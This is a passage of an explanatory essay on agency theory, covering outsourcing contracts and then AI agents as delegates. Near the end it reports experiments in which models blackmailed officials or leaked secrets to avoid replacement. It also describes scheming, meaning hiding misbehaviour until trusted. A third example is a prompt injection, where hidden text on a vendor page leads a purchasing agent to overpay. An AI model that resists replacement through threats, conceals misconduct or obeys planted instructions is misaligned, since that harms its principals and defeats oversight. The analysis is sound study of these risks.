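# Agency theory and the outsourcing of work to AI systems

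## Agency theory and the outsourcing contract

Agency theory is a branch of economics that studies what happens when one party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent, and cannot fully observe how the agent does it. Economists developed the theory in the 1970s, largely with shareholders and company managers in mind, and researchers have since applied it to insurance, sales pay, franchising and the outsourcing of computing work. Companies now also outsource work to AI systems. How well the theory fits this newer arrangement depends on what economists assumed about people, so this section begins with the human case.

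In agency theory, an agent is any party that acts for a principal. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel Prize lecture (2016), includes lawyers, doctors and chief executives among its examples. The term is older than the software products now sold as "AI agents" and does not refer to them.

A company that receives thousands of supplier invoices a month may pay an outside contractor to process them. The company is the principal, usually called the "client" in outsourcing. The contractor's clerks check each invoice against the purchase order and the delivery record, enter it in the accounts and release it for payment. A careless clerk misses things a careful one would notice, such as a second bill for the same delivery or a change in a familiar supplier's bank details, and the client may find out months later or never.

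### Hidden facts, hidden conduct and their cost

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, define an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more persons (the principal) engage another (the agent) to perform a service for them and give the agent some authority to make decisions. A clerk who releases payments, for example, decides many times a day what happens to the client's money. They reason that if both sides pursue their own advantage, the agent will probably not always decide as the principal would wish.

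The client lacks information at two points. Before signing, it knows less than the contractor does about the contractor's ability or quality. Economists call this hidden information, or adverse selection. After signing, the client cannot watch the clerks at work, and the contractor can take advantage of that. This is hidden action, or moral hazard. Eisenhardt (1989), in *Agency Theory*, illustrates both with a research scientist. Adverse selection occurs when the scientist claims expertise that the employer cannot judge, and moral hazard occurs when the scientist spends company time on a private project too complex for management to detect.

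Hidden information and hidden action have different remedies. For hidden information, *Agency Theory* (Zhang and Papagiannidis, 2025) describes screening (reference checks, trial assignments), signals that are hard to fake (certificates, audited track records), and offers that lead agents to sort themselves. For example, low pay during a trial period with a rise on completion deters applicants who do not expect to last. For hidden action, the principal can watch the agent or tie the agent's pay to something the principal can measure.

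All of this costs money, and Jensen and Meckling gave the total a name. Agency cost is the sum of three items:

- monitoring costs, which the principal spends to learn about and limit the agent's conduct (audits, but also budget limits and operating rules);
- bonding costs, which the agent takes on to guarantee its conduct, for instance by giving a warranty, posting a deposit or accepting limits on its own powers;
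- the residual loss, meaning the harm to the principal that remains after both.

Their main case is an owner-manager who sells part of a firm. A sole owner who spends a dollar of the firm's money on thicker office carpets is a dollar poorer. After selling 5% of the shares, the same person loses only 95 cents, and so buys somewhat more carpet. Investors can foresee this and pay less for the shares. Because the seller bears the cost of the investors' distrust, the seller gains by letting them monitor. A similar logic applies to a contractor in a competitive market. If clients expect careless work, they will offer a careless worker's price, so a contractor who can cheaply prove otherwise has a strong incentive to do so.

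Jensen and Meckling also warn against treating any agency cost as proof of waste, because no client can get perfect obedience at no cost. A client deciding whether to outsource its invoices has to compare the contractor with its own accounts department, whose employees are agents too.

### Paying for conduct or paying for results

Eisenhardt's 1989 review sorts contracts by what they pay for. A behaviour-based contract, such as a salary, pays for time or for following a specified process. An outcome-based contract, such as a sales commission, pays for measured results. Eisenhardt argues that when the principal can see what the agent does, it should pay for behaviour. Results depend partly on luck, so paying for them would needlessly expose the agent to risk, and an agent with one job usually minds risk more than a principal with many investments. When the principal cannot see what the agent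 does, it can either pay for reports, supervision or audits to find out, or pay for results and accept that the agent will want compensation for the risk.

Which is cheaper depends on the task and the parties. Eisenhardt sets out the conditions as propositions, the most useful of which for outsourcing are these:

| Condition | Contract it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The principal has good information on the agent's conduct | Behaviour-based | It can pay directly for what it wants |
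| The principal can specify the right conduct in advance | Behaviour-based | Departures are easy to spot; a shop cashier's job is like this, an entrepreneur's is not |
| Results are easy to measure | Outcome-based | The measure is cheap and hard to dispute |
| Results depend heavily on luck | Behaviour-based | Shifting the risk to the agent is expensive |
| The parties' goals conflict sharply | Outcome-based | Pay on results brings the goals closer together |
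| The relationship is long | Behaviour-based | The principal learns to judge the agent's conduct |

Invoice processing has features from both sides of this table. A client can write down in advance how to match an invoice to a purchase order, but not easily how to tell when an invoice "looks wrong". A bounced payment shows up at once, while a duplicate payment may not surface until the next year's audit. This helps explain why real contracts combine the two forms. Zhang and Papagiannidis give the example of a fixed salary plus a bonus, and Eisenhardt treats the pure types as the ends of a continuum.

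Some evidence suggests that businesses choose roughly as the theory predicts. Eisenhardt (1985), in *Control*, surveyed 54 speciality shops in one shopping centre in the San Francisco Bay Area and asked which paid their sales staff by salary and which partly by commission. The prediction used four factors: how far the shop could specify the selling job in advance, how closely managers could watch the staff, how costly commissions were to administer, and how risky the trade was. Together they classified 83% of the shops correctly, compared with 61% if every shop were assigned to the larger group. How far the job could be specified was the strongest predictor. Shops where selling meant long conversations with customers tended to pay commission, while those where it meant working a till tended to pay salaries. Risk, which gets much attention in the mathematical models, was the weakest predictor.

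This result is encouraging but limited. The 83% describes the same shops that supplied the data, so it probably makes the theory look slightly better than it is. The study also doesn't show that shops that behave this way earn more. Research on outsourced IT work offers a closer test.

A client that pays for conduct must also be able to recognize good conduct. *The Management of Complex Tasks in Organizations*, a paper on developing information systems, proposes that knowledge of the task is a key determinant of which kind of control people use. A client that has never run an accounts department may learn little from the clerks' screens, even with full access to them.

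### The invoice contract with a human contractor

A small calculation shows how the pieces fit together. The figures are an illustration only, in whatever currency unit the reader likes.

Careful work costs the contractor 10 a batch and gets the batch right with probability 0.9, while careless work costs 4 and gets it right with probability 0.6. The client can see whether a batch is right but not how carefully the clerks worked. Assume that the contractor cares only about average profit and would otherwise earn nothing. Assume also that the client can withhold payment but cannot make the contractor pay, a rule economists call limited liability.

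A flat fee fails at once. If the client pays 10 a batch whatever happens, the contractor works carelessly and pockets 6. So let the client pay a price *p* only when the batch comes out right. The price has to pass two tests, which Holmström's lecture sets out in general form. The contractor must be willing to take the job at all (the participation constraint), and it must prefer careful work to careless work once it has the job (the incentive constraint):

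- participation: 0.9*p* − 10 ≥ 0, so *p* must be at least 11.1;
- incentive: 0.9*p* − 10 ≥ 0.6*p* − 4, so *p* must be at least 20.

The incentive constraint determines the price. At a price of 15, careful work would earn the contractor 3.5 a batch and careless work 5, so the contractor would choose careless work. At 20 the two earn the same, and by the usual convention the contractor then does what the client wants. Its expected pay is 0.9 × 20 = 18 and the work costs it 10, which leaves 8. The client pays this 8 because it cannot see the work, not because the contractor has any special skill.

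The 8 is often only a transfer between the two parties, but the high price can also stop useful work from happening. Careful work costs 6 more than careless work and adds 0.3 to the chance of success, so it is worth doing whenever a correct batch is worth more than 20 to the client. But the client can get careless work for a flat 4 and must pay 18 for careful work, so it will choose careful work only if a correct batch is worth more than about 47. For batches worth between 20 and 47, the client settles for careless work, even though the extra care would add more value than it costs.

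Now suppose the contractor has money to lose. The client could pay 12 for a correct batch and collect 8 from the contractor for a failed one. The gap between success and failure is still 20, so the contractor still works carefully, but its expected pay falls to 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 8 = 10, exactly its cost. A deposit that the contractor forfeits on failure has the same effect and is an example of bonding. Holmström makes the general point that if the agent does not mind risk, the principal can do as well as if it saw everything by letting the agent bear the whole result. But even a careful contractor fails one batch in ten, so one that dislikes risk will want extra pay for bearing it. A contractor without assets cannot offer the deposit.

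The client's other option is to look. Say it audits 40% of batches, picked at random, and that an audit always exposes careless work, never condemns careful work, and voids the payment when it finds carelessness. A careless contractor now gets paid only if the batch comes out right and also escapes the audit, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The incentive constraint becomes

0.9*p* − 10 ≥ 0.36*p* − 4,

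and a price of 11.1 is enough. That is also the lowest price at which the contractor will take the job, so its surplus vanishes. Expected pay drops from 18 to 10. The client saves 8 a batch and performs 0.4 audits a batch to get it, so for a client that would otherwise pay 18, the audits are worth buying while each costs less than 20. At 5 an audit, monitoring comes to 2 a batch and the whole bill to 12.

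The first audits save more than later ones. Auditing 20% of batches would bring the price down to 14.3, saving about 5 of the 8 that auditing 40% would save. A client whose audits cost nearly 20 each would therefore do better to audit fewer than 40% of batches.

Oddly, these audits never catch anyone, because they make the contractor work carefully. A cost-cutting manager may well conclude that they are useless. Holmström notes the same oddity in the general model. Under the best contract, the principal sets pay as a statistician would, rewarding results that are more likely under high effort and punishing those more likely under low effort, even though the principal already knows which effort the contract will produce.

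This leads to what economists call the informativeness principle. An extra measure is worth putting in a contract only if it gives the principal information about the agent's conduct that the existing measures do not. The audit meets this test because it can expose careless work even in a batch that came out right. Holmström uses burglary insurance to illustrate a measure that fails it. If precautions affect whether a break-in happens but not how much the burglars take, the policyholder should pay a fixed deductible and the insurer should cover the rest. Similarly, if the size of a mistaken payment depends only on the size of the invoice, fining the contractor in proportion to the loss increases the contractor's risk without giving the principal any more information about its work. Comparing the contractor with others handling similar invoices would be more useful, since it helps the principal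 distinguish bad work from a month that was hard for every contractor.

### When part of the work goes unmeasured

So far the work has had one requirement, and the client could check whether it was met. Real invoice work also includes things the figures don't record, such as patience with a confused supplier or a phone call about changed bank details that prevents a fraud. In his lecture, Holmström cites the American bank Wells Fargo, where some managers responded to strong but misaligned bonuses by selling phony accounts.

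Holmström had taken up this problem earlier with the economist Paul Milgrom. Their *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) models an agent who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. Pay then makes the agent work harder and also influences which tasks the agent works on. If only the measured task earns a bonus, the agent spends time on it at the expense of the others. Their best-known example is the proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and skill in speaking and writing.

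For two tasks, of which the principal can measure only the first, they derive the best bonus rate α:

α = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² · (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is the amount by which effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which each task becomes more tiring as the agent does more of it. r is the agent's aversion to risk, and σ² is the noise in the measurement. The denominator reflects the old trade-off between incentives and risk. The new part is the numerator, which subtracts the value of the unmeasured effort that the bonus drives out from the value of the measured effort. The bonus should shrink, possibly to zero, when the tasks compete for the agent's time (C₁₂ is positive), and grow when doing one makes the other easier.

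Holmstrom and Milgrom give an extreme example in which a homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or good advice. If the job is worthless without those unmeasured qualities, the best contract of the kind they study is a flat fee with no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder does not mind risk. The flat fee works because they assume the builder will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, since work up to a point is not unpleasant, and will divide that effort as the homeowner asks. The contractor in the invoice calculation has no such goodwill, which is why a flat fee produced careless work there. Weak incentives are therefore a sensible response to poor measurement only when the agent already has some willingness to do the work.

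The theory offers alternatives to weak incentive pay. The client can split the work by how easy it is to measure, paying one contractor by results for routine matching and another a flat fee for doubtful invoices. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that such a split is optimal in their model, though they concede that some tasks cannot be separated. For example, the same clerk must handle both speed and care on an invoice. The client can also restrict what the agent may do. Rules are a substitute for bonuses, and on this account the rigid rules of a bureaucracy are a reasonable response to work that nobody can measure well. As the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016) explains, parties who cannot specify what to do in every eventuality can instead agree in advance who has the right to decide, and in complex dealings this becomes an alternative to paying for performance.

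Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fast-food chains as evidence for their theory. Franchisees, who own their restaurants, keep at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus on sales or profit. They also cite electronics firms, which tended to employ sales staff rather than use independent representatives where individual sales were hard to measure. Both patterns are consistent with the theory but provide little evidence about the mechanism, and Holmstrom and Milgrom offer two different explanations of the electronics data.

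### What the solution takes for granted

Critics have long disliked agency theory's picture of people. Eisenhardt reports that the sociologist Charles Perrow called the theory dangerous and complained that it ignores employers' exploitation of workers. Eisenhardt answers that the theory gives a valid but partial view and works best alongside other theories. Eisenhardt also notes that an agent that shares the principal's goals will do what the principal wants whether or not anyone is watching.

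For the invoice contract the more pressing matter is how much the answer owes to facts about human contractors. There are five of them, and none comes automatically with a piece of software:

- The contractor has interests of its own. Careless work saves 6 a batch, and somebody gets to keep the 6.
- It responds to pay and penalties. Raising the price from 15 to 20 changes how the clerks work, and so does the threat of a voided payment.
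- It works at a human pace. The client can audit two batches in five, and can stop the work before a bad habit has spread through thousands of invoices.
- It can explain its conduct. An audit that separates careless work from bad luck usually involves asking a clerk what happened and checking the answer against the records.
- It has assets to lose. A deposit of 8 deters only a party that owns 8 and would miss it.

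## What research on human IT contractors found

Outsourced computing work is well suited to testing agency theory because clients find software hard to judge, contractors often work in another country, and the contracts leave written records. Since the early 1990s, researchers have modeled these contracts and collected data on hundreds of them. Much of this research compares two ways of paying contractors.

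### Fixed price and time-and-materials

Under a fixed-price contract, the client and contractor agree in advance on one price for a specified job, and the contractor pays for any extra time it takes. *The Power of Renegotiation and Monitoring in Software Outsourcing* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2021) models a version in which the price covers development, testing and maintenance. Under a time-and-materials contract, the client pays for the effort the contractor reports, typically hours at an agreed rate plus expenses, and so pays for any overrun. The paper cites a KPMG report on 727 IT outsourcing contracts from 2017, together worth $137.2 billion. Fixed-price contracts made up over 49% of the deal value and time-and-materials contracts about 2%.

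A time-and-materials contract is behaviour-based in Eisenhardt's sense because it pays for time. A fixed-price contract is harder to classify because it resembles the flat fee that failed in the invoice calculation, but lets the client refuse software that does not meet the specification. Under a fixed price, the contractor has a strong incentive to cut costs and none to supply anything the specification leaves out.

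The legal scholar Geis (2006) explains in *Business Outsourcing and the Agency Cost Problem* that cost-plus and fixed-price contracts both invite abuse. A contractor that adds a markup to its costs earns more by working inefficiently. One with a fixed price can do shoddy work or take excessive risks and still collect the full sum. Capping a time-and-materials bill does not solve the problem. With a 20% markup and a limit of $1 million a year, for example, the contractor may do too much work early in the year and too little as it nears the limit.

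Dey, Fan and Zhang (2010), in *Design and Analysis of Contracts for Software Outsourcing*, compare types of contract in a model that includes quality, delivery time, cost and support after delivery. They find that fixed-price contracts are relatively inefficient but often appropriate for simple projects with a short development time. This is plausible because a badly set price does less harm on a small job, and the client saves the cost of checking hours. Time-and-materials contracts work well for more complex projects if the client can audit the contractor efficiently and effectively.

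The model of Huang and colleagues helps explain why auditing matters so much. Suppose the client pays *r* for each unit of effort the contractor reports and discovers a false report with probability φ. Discovery costs the contractor *s* for each invented unit. Inventing a unit brings in *r* and costs φ*s* on average, so the contractor reports honestly only if φ is at least *r*/*s*. As an illustration, if the client pays 100 per hour and discovery costs the contractor 250 per invented hour, the client must catch at least 40% of false reports. If discovery costs less than 100, the contractor gains by lying even if the client catches every false report.

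A third type of contract, the quality-level agreement, ties payment to the quality of the finished system. Dey, Fan and Zhang find that it can achieve the first-best solution, the result the client would get if it could see everything the contractor did. The reasoning is probably the same as for the invoice contractor that put up its own money. But the parties must first agree on how to measure quality, which is difficult for most software.

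A software project also depends on the client's work, because a contractor cannot build the right system for a client that never explains what it needs. Tang and Liu (2025) therefore model software projects in which neither side can observe the other's effort, so the contract has to motivate both.

### Does the contract change the quality?

For *The role of contracts on quality and returns to quality* (2010), Gopal and Koka analysed 100 software projects by a leading Indian contractor and found that quality was higher on the fixed-price ones, contrary to what Geis's reasoning suggests. They attribute this to the contractor assigning better-trained staff to fixed-price projects because it faces the most risk on them. Higher quality was also associated with higher profit margins, but only on fixed-price projects.

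This makes sense if the contractor has to pay to fix defects. Huang and colleagues cite an IBM estimate that a bug costs $1,500 to fix during testing and $10,000 once the system is in use. A contractor whose fixed price includes maintenance saves the difference by finding the bug early. A contractor on a time-and-materials contract may be able to bill the client for the repair.

Another possible explanation is that the fixed-price projects were easier. The contracts were not assigned at random. In *Contracts in Offshore Software Development*, a 2003 study of 93 projects by a leading Indian contractor, Gopal and colleagues found that uncertain requirements, large teams and staff shortages made time-and-materials contracts more likely. Clients who know exactly what they want may get both a fixed price and better software.

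Bargaining further complicates the comparison. According to Huang and colleagues, a 2008 study by Gopal and Sivaramakrishnan found that contractors prefer fixed prices for larger and longer projects, where they can profit more from knowing the costs better than the client does. The choice of contract may therefore reflect which side had more bargaining power as well as what suited the work.

The amount of detail in a contract depends on the project. Chen and Bharadwaj (2009), in *An Empirical Analysis of Contract Structures in IT Outsourcing*, coded the clauses of 112 contracts from US securities filings. The results broadly supported their prediction that clauses vary with the transaction and the relationship. Benaroch, Lichtenstein and Fink (2016), in *Contract Design Choices and the Balance of Ex-Ante and Ex-Post Transaction Costs*, examined 210 software contracts of one large European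 bank and found that a preference for time-and-materials cancelled out the effect of uncertainty on how extensive the contract was. Fink, Lichtenstein and Wyss (2013), in *Ex post adaptations and hybrid contracts in software development services*, argue that volatile specifications lead to many variations on both fixed-price and time-and-materials contracts. Differences in results between contract types may therefore reflect differences between the projects as well as the contracts.

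### More measures, less satisfaction

Fitoussi and Gurbaxani (2012), in *IT Outsourcing Contracts and Performance Measurement*, studied how large companies measure the IT work they outsource. In 2005 they approached senior IT executives at 291 companies, and executives at 42 of them described 55 contracts. For each contract, the executives listed the performance measures it included. They also rated nine goals on scales from 1 to 5, both for importance and for how far the contract had met their expectations.

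Savings on IT are easier to measure than improvements in quality. The multitask result implies that a client who cares about quality should be wary of rewarding savings, and these clients behaved accordingly. For each additional point of importance they gave to quality relative to cost, the odds that the contract measured cost savings were about a third lower, though this estimate is imprecise because there were so few contracts. Clients who cared more about quality also used more measures overall.

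Surprisingly, more measures went with less satisfaction. For each additional measure, the executives' rating of how well the contract had improved quality fell by about 0.1 points. Five more measures would therefore lower the rating by half a point, compared with an average of 3.2.

Fitoussi and Gurbaxani explain this with the multitask model. Suppose good service requires both speed and attention to detail. If the client measures only speed, the contractor takes shortcuts and scores very well on speed. If the client also measures detail, the contractor must give up some speed. The service as a whole may improve, but a client who expected the best possible score on both will be disappointed.

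The study does not test this explanation directly. The executives rated quality as a whole, so a lower rating could simply mean worse service. Clients may also write more measures into contracts they expect to go badly. Fitoussi and Gurbaxani acknowledge that they cannot separate causation from correlation. Their only measure of success is a rating by a client executive, who may have approved the deal and whose expectations are part of that rating.

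Fitoussi and Gurbaxani report that contractors often describe exceeding many service targets and still leaving the client dissatisfied. In one example they cite, Xerox's contract with the computer services company EDS had detailed measures for many goals but not for some less tangible ones. Some years later, Xerox felt that EDS had underinvested in the work needed to meet the less tangible goals.

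A larger study suggests that clients may do better to specify how the contractor works. Langer and Mani (2018), in *Impact of Formal Controls on Client Satisfaction and Profitability*, used data on 390 strategic outsourcing contracts to compare controls on output, activities and the contractor's capabilities. Activity and capability controls were associated with higher client satisfaction and higher contractor profits. Output controls affected satisfaction and profits differently, which suggests a trade-off between them. The larger sample makes chance a less likely explanation, but these clients also chose their controls, and a contractor with good processes may be more willing to accept rules about those processes.

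### Monitoring and renegotiation

Clients can also change a contract after it starts. Huang and colleagues cite an estimate by the research firm Gartner that about 75% of outsourcing relationships go through renegotiation. They show that renegotiation can increase investment as well as reduce it. Economists have often worried about the reduction, because a party that expects the other to demand concessions later will invest less now.

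In one model, a contractor writes a custom system for a client and chooses between high and low effort. High effort reduces the number of bugs, but luck also affects it, and neither side knows the result until the code is written. They can then shorten the agreed testing time and use the system sooner if the code is better than expected, or test for longer if it is worse. Revising the testing time creates value, which they divide according to their bargaining power.

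A contractor that expects a large share of this value has a reason to write better code from the start. Monitoring is then unnecessary, and renegotiation substitutes for it. A contractor with little bargaining power expects only a small share, so the client may need to monitor as well. In that case the two are complements: monitoring produces better code, and better code makes renegotiation more valuable. The client's best choice also depends on what each costs:

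| | Monitoring is cheap | Monitoring is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Renegotiation is cheap | Both, if the contractor has little bargaining power; otherwise only renegotiation | Only renegotiation |
| Renegotiation is expensive | Only monitoring | Neither |

Huang and colleagues find that the client should not monitor when the system is either very simple or very complex, which is not quite what Dey, Fan and Zhang's result might suggest. The contractor works hard on a very simple system anyway. It will not work hard on a very complex one under either contract, and paying for reported effort would only tempt it to lie.

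These results come from a model, and the accompanying cases are illustrations. British Columbia's health ministry had a time-and-materials contract with IBM and still renegotiated it. The expected price rose from $16.2 million to $73.5 million, for much more work. The case shows that clients sometimes use both time-and-materials contracts and renegotiation, but not that renegotiation made IBM work harder.

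### Five defences in real contracts

Geis examined about 89 outsourcing documents from US securities filings, dated 1996 to 2006. Geis did not count how often each clause appeared, because companies may keep many of their contracts secret. The documents still show what clients with good lawyers ask for, and Geis groups these clients' defences under five headings.

The oil company BP Amoco used staged commitment when it outsourced much of its personnel administration to a firm called Exult in 1999. The main agreement was vague about the actual work and left the tasks and service levels to later documents, so BP could commit less if it lost trust in Exult. The deal also covered only the United States and the United Kingdom at first, with a procedure for adding other countries.

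Another defence is to use several suppliers. The Indian phone company Bharti Airtel divided its customer calls among four regions, each with a different contractor. In some regions it hired two, so that neither could blame poor results on the local market. It also kept its own call centre for its most valuable customers, which gave it a benchmark. Holmström's theory recommends comparing contractors in this way, though the client loses economies of scale and has more coordination to do.

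Incentive pay can include fines for missing service levels or a share of any savings. It can also encourage the wrong behavior. Bharti paid its contractors per call, which encouraged efficiency but, as Geis notes, may also have pressured them to rush each call.

Monitoring and control rights let the client inspect the contractor's records or make some decisions for it. The travel company Priceline, for example, dictated opening hours and training requirements to its call-centre contractor, Calltech. Some clients also control the choice of subcontractors, and a case from 2003 shows why. The medical centre of the University of California, San Francisco received an email from a woman in Pakistan who threatened to publish patients' records unless she was paid. The centre had hired a local firm to transcribe doctors' notes. That firm had passed the work to a woman in Florida, who had passed it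 to a man who may not have existed, and from there it had reached Pakistan. The centre had never heard of most of the parties in this delegation chain.

The client's last protection is the right to end the contract. Contracts usually distinguish between leaving "for cause", when the contractor has failed, and leaving "for convenience", when the client pays a fee. Priceline could leave Calltech for convenience with 90 days' notice, for a fee of no more than the previous month's bill. Such rights expose the contractor to losses. For example, the bank JP Morgan Chase cancelled a $5 billion contract with IBM 18 months into a planned seven years. However, a large fee can give the contractor a reason to perform badly enough that the client leaves, but not so badly that the client can prove cause.

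Geis argues that these defences have become cheaper and that this helps explain the growth of outsourcing. The usual explanation is that better communications gave companies access to cheap foreign labour. Geis adds that the same improvements, along with standard ways of measuring common tasks, made contractors easier to watch. In the invoice example, careful work cost the client 18 a batch without audits and 12 with audits at 5 each. A client whose own accounts department could do the job equally well for 15 would outsource it only if audits were cheap.

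The argument is sensible, but Geis admits having no quantitative evidence for it. Better communications also make it easier for a company to run its own office abroad, so they favour outsourcing only if the cost of dealing with outsiders falls faster than the cost of managing employees at a distance.

### Findings that depend on people

Some of these results depend on people doing the work. Gopal and Koka attribute the higher quality of fixed-price software to the contractor assigning better-trained employees to it. Gopal and Sivaramakrishnan found that contractors prefer time-and-materials contracts when they fear that employees will leave the project. Time-and-materials pricing also relies on hours being a useful indication of effort and cost, as they are for a salaried programmer.

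The penalty for false reports in Huang and colleagues' model is the loss of reputation and future business rather than a fine, so it deters only a party that cares about its future. The incentive from renegotiation likewise requires a contractor that will work harder now for a share of later gains.

Contracts between people also leave room for trust. In *The Asymmetric Benefits of Relational Governance*, Gopal and Koka (2009) study how informal cooperation between client and contractor works alongside the formal contract, and argue that the benefits of this cooperation depend on how the two sides share the risk. Clients who set rules about training and qualifications make a similar assumption about people, that someone who has learned to do a job well will usually keep doing it well.

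Staged commitment and exit rights depend less on who does the work, because they put pressure on a firm that wants revenue, as firms selling AI agents also do. Fitoussi and Gurbaxani's finding about measures is harder to classify, because their explanation assumes a contractor who shifts limited effort towards whatever the client measures.

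## Who the agent is when an AI system does the work

A client that outsources invoice processing to a human contractor can pay, audit and dismiss that contractor. When an AI agent does the work, the client may have to pay one party, audit another and dismiss a third. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and carries out tasks with little human involvement, using tools such as an accounts system or a bank's payment service. A vendor runs the software, a developer trained the model, and some of the client's employees usually supervise the work. The AI agent, the vendor, the developer or the supervising employees could each be the agent in the sense used in agency theory.

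### Four candidates

The AI system is the obvious candidate for the agent because it does the work. It decides which invoices match and which to pay, and Jensen and Meckling's definition of an agency relationship includes delegating this kind of decision. But the system signs no contract, owns nothing and keeps none of the fee.

When a vendor's AI agent pays a customer's bills, the vendor signs the contract and keeps the fee, though it may never look at an invoice. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, separates two powers that a human contractor usually holds together. The mandate is the authority to act for a principal, who can revoke it. Ownership is the power to keep the software running or shut it down. A vendor can own an AI agent while the customer controls its mandate, so the customer can withdraw the agent's permission to pay bills but can't switch the software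 off.

The developer shapes the AI agent's conduct before the client starts using it. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, compare companies with systems of AI agents. In a company, management sets the goals, and incentives depend largely on contracts. In an AI system, the user or provider sets the goals, and incentives come from a reward function, a formula that scores the system's behaviour.

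The client's supervisors are agents in the ordinary sense, with salaries and a temptation to slack, but the AI agent may choose what they look at, which is unusual. Guggenberger, Lämmermann and colleagues (2023) study this reversed arrangement in *Task delegation from AI to humans*, and they treat the AI as the principal. One example is the company Vara's breast-screening system, which handles the scans it is confident about and refers the rest to a radiologist. The label "principal" seems wrong for software that refers doubtful invoices to an accounts clerk, because the client still pays the clerk and bears the loss. But the client now depends on the software to decide which invoices the clerk sees.

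### Three delegation chains

In the earlier calculation, careless work saved the human contractor 6 per batch. Asking who would keep that saving in an AI arrangement is a good way to find the hidden action.

| Arrangement | Delegation chain | Main hidden action |
|---|---|---|
| The client builds its own AI agent | Client, its own staff, AI agent; a developer supplies the model | Supervisors approve payments without reading them |
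| A vendor supplies the AI agent | Client, vendor, AI agent; a developer supplies the model to the vendor | The vendor saves on checks, testing or the model |
| A human outsourcing firm uses an AI agent | Client, outsourcing firm, its clerks, AI agent; a vendor and a developer stand behind it | The firm charges for human care and supplies less of it |

A client that builds its own AI agent pays for the computing and any second check of the work, so skimping on them saves its own money and deceives nobody. The hidden action is now that of the client's employees. A supervisor can approve a day's invoices without opening any of them, and the approval log will look the same as a careful colleague's. The model's developer is only a supplier here, but it can still cause harm without the client noticing, for example by changing the model after the client has tested it.

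A vendor that charges a fixed fee per batch keeps whatever it saves. Running each invoice through the model twice costs money, and so does having engineers investigate odd results. The client sees the payments but none of this effort. Much of the calculation for the human contractor therefore applies to the vendor.

The third arrangement is the hardest for the client to observe. The client may believe that it is buying clerks' attention when the clerks are only approving a machine's output. Under a time-and-materials contract, the firm could bill for hours that nobody worked. If the vendor skimps, the outsourcing firm suffers first, and the client has no contract with the vendor. The San Francisco medical centre whose records reached Pakistan was in a similar position, although people did the work at every stage.

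The chain can also grow during the work. Xian and colleagues describe designs in which the AI agent that receives a request delegates tool use to other AI agents, which other companies may provide. The legal scholar Kolt (2026) explains in *Governing AI Agents* that the common law's default rule lets a human agent appoint a subagent only if the agent reasonably believes the principal consents, or in an emergency when the agent cannot reach the principal. Kolt thinks the rule might be adaptable to AI agents but doubts that it would settle every question, such as whether the subagent must report to the human principal or only to the AI agent that appointed it.

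Longer chains lose more of what the client wanted. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) give a simple formula for this loss in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. If each handover preserves the principal's intent with probability 1 − ε, then *k* handovers lose a share 1 − (1 − ε)^*k* of it. With ε at 3%, five handovers lose 14.1% and ten lose 26.3%. The 3% is an assumption, and the formula doesn't account for later links correcting earlier mistakes. Such corrections are possible in invoice work, because anyone along the chain can compare a payment with the purchase order. Darapaneni and colleagues also want at least one link to check against an independent source.

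### The case for calling software an agent

On the usual account, an agency problem arises when one party delegates work to another, the two have unequal information, and their objectives diverge. An AI agent that pays invoices clearly meets the first of these conditions.

In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue that AI systems meet the other two as well. They focus mainly on systems where one AI model divides a job among several others, but they also cover people who delegate to AI.

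They argue that the principal will miss some relevant facts about what an AI agent knew and did, for two reasons. First, the agent receives material for its task, such as instructions and search results, that the principal doesn't automatically see. Second, giving the principal all of it would take too much time and effort. A person might need longer to read the full record than to do the job, and a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer. A supervising model could read more of the record than a person would, but it can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and models tend to lose information in long texts.

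Some evidence of diverging objectives comes from experiments. In simulations by Lynch and colleagues, models from every developer tested sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. Researchers call the covert pursuit of such goals "scheming". Rauba and colleagues classify it as moral hazard when a model misbehaves now and hides it, and as adverse selection when a model behaves well until people trust it with more power. They admit that the line between the two is blurred, because it isn't clear what counts as signing a contract with a model, and suggest treating its public release as the signing.

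They also answer three objections. One is that economic models assume rational agents, when even people are often irrational. They reply that rationality is a useful simplification, and that it suits AI models better than people because developers train the models to optimise something. But although training rewards a model for scoring well, a model that did so may not pursue that score, or any other stable goal, when it later does a job such as processing invoices.

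Another objection is that better technology will let principals see everything. The reply to this objection is stronger. Even a complete view of a model's internal calculations would not reliably reveal what the model was going to do, and a principal that could easily check every step would have little reason to delegate.

The last objection is that no mechanism will work on AI the way contracts work on people. The reply is that a designer can restrict the possible outcomes or offer incentives. Restrictions work even on software with no goals, as any bank's payment limit shows. Incentives work only on something that responds to them, and whether AI does is in dispute.

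### Divergence without interests

Many writers deny that software has interests that could diverge from anyone's. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, a 2026 paper on whether websites should admit people's AI agents, treats an AI agent as the user's chosen tool, much like a browser, and holds that the agent gains no private benefit from its access to websites. Kolt quotes older legal scholars who make the same point, including Margaret Jane Radin's remark that computers "do not embezzle", but notes that they wrote decades before today's systems. Kolt finds limited but growing evidence that current AI agents pursue self-interest.

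Darapaneni and colleagues accept that an AI agent has no interests of its own but argue that an agency problem can still arise. They imagine a manufacturer whose AI agent can reorder supplies for up to 50,000 rupees at a time. One vendor's catalogue page contains hidden advice to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The AI agent follows this advice and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. If every order were for the full amount, the manufacturer would overpay by about 330,000 rupees without any greed on the buyer's side.

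They trace such losses to three gaps:

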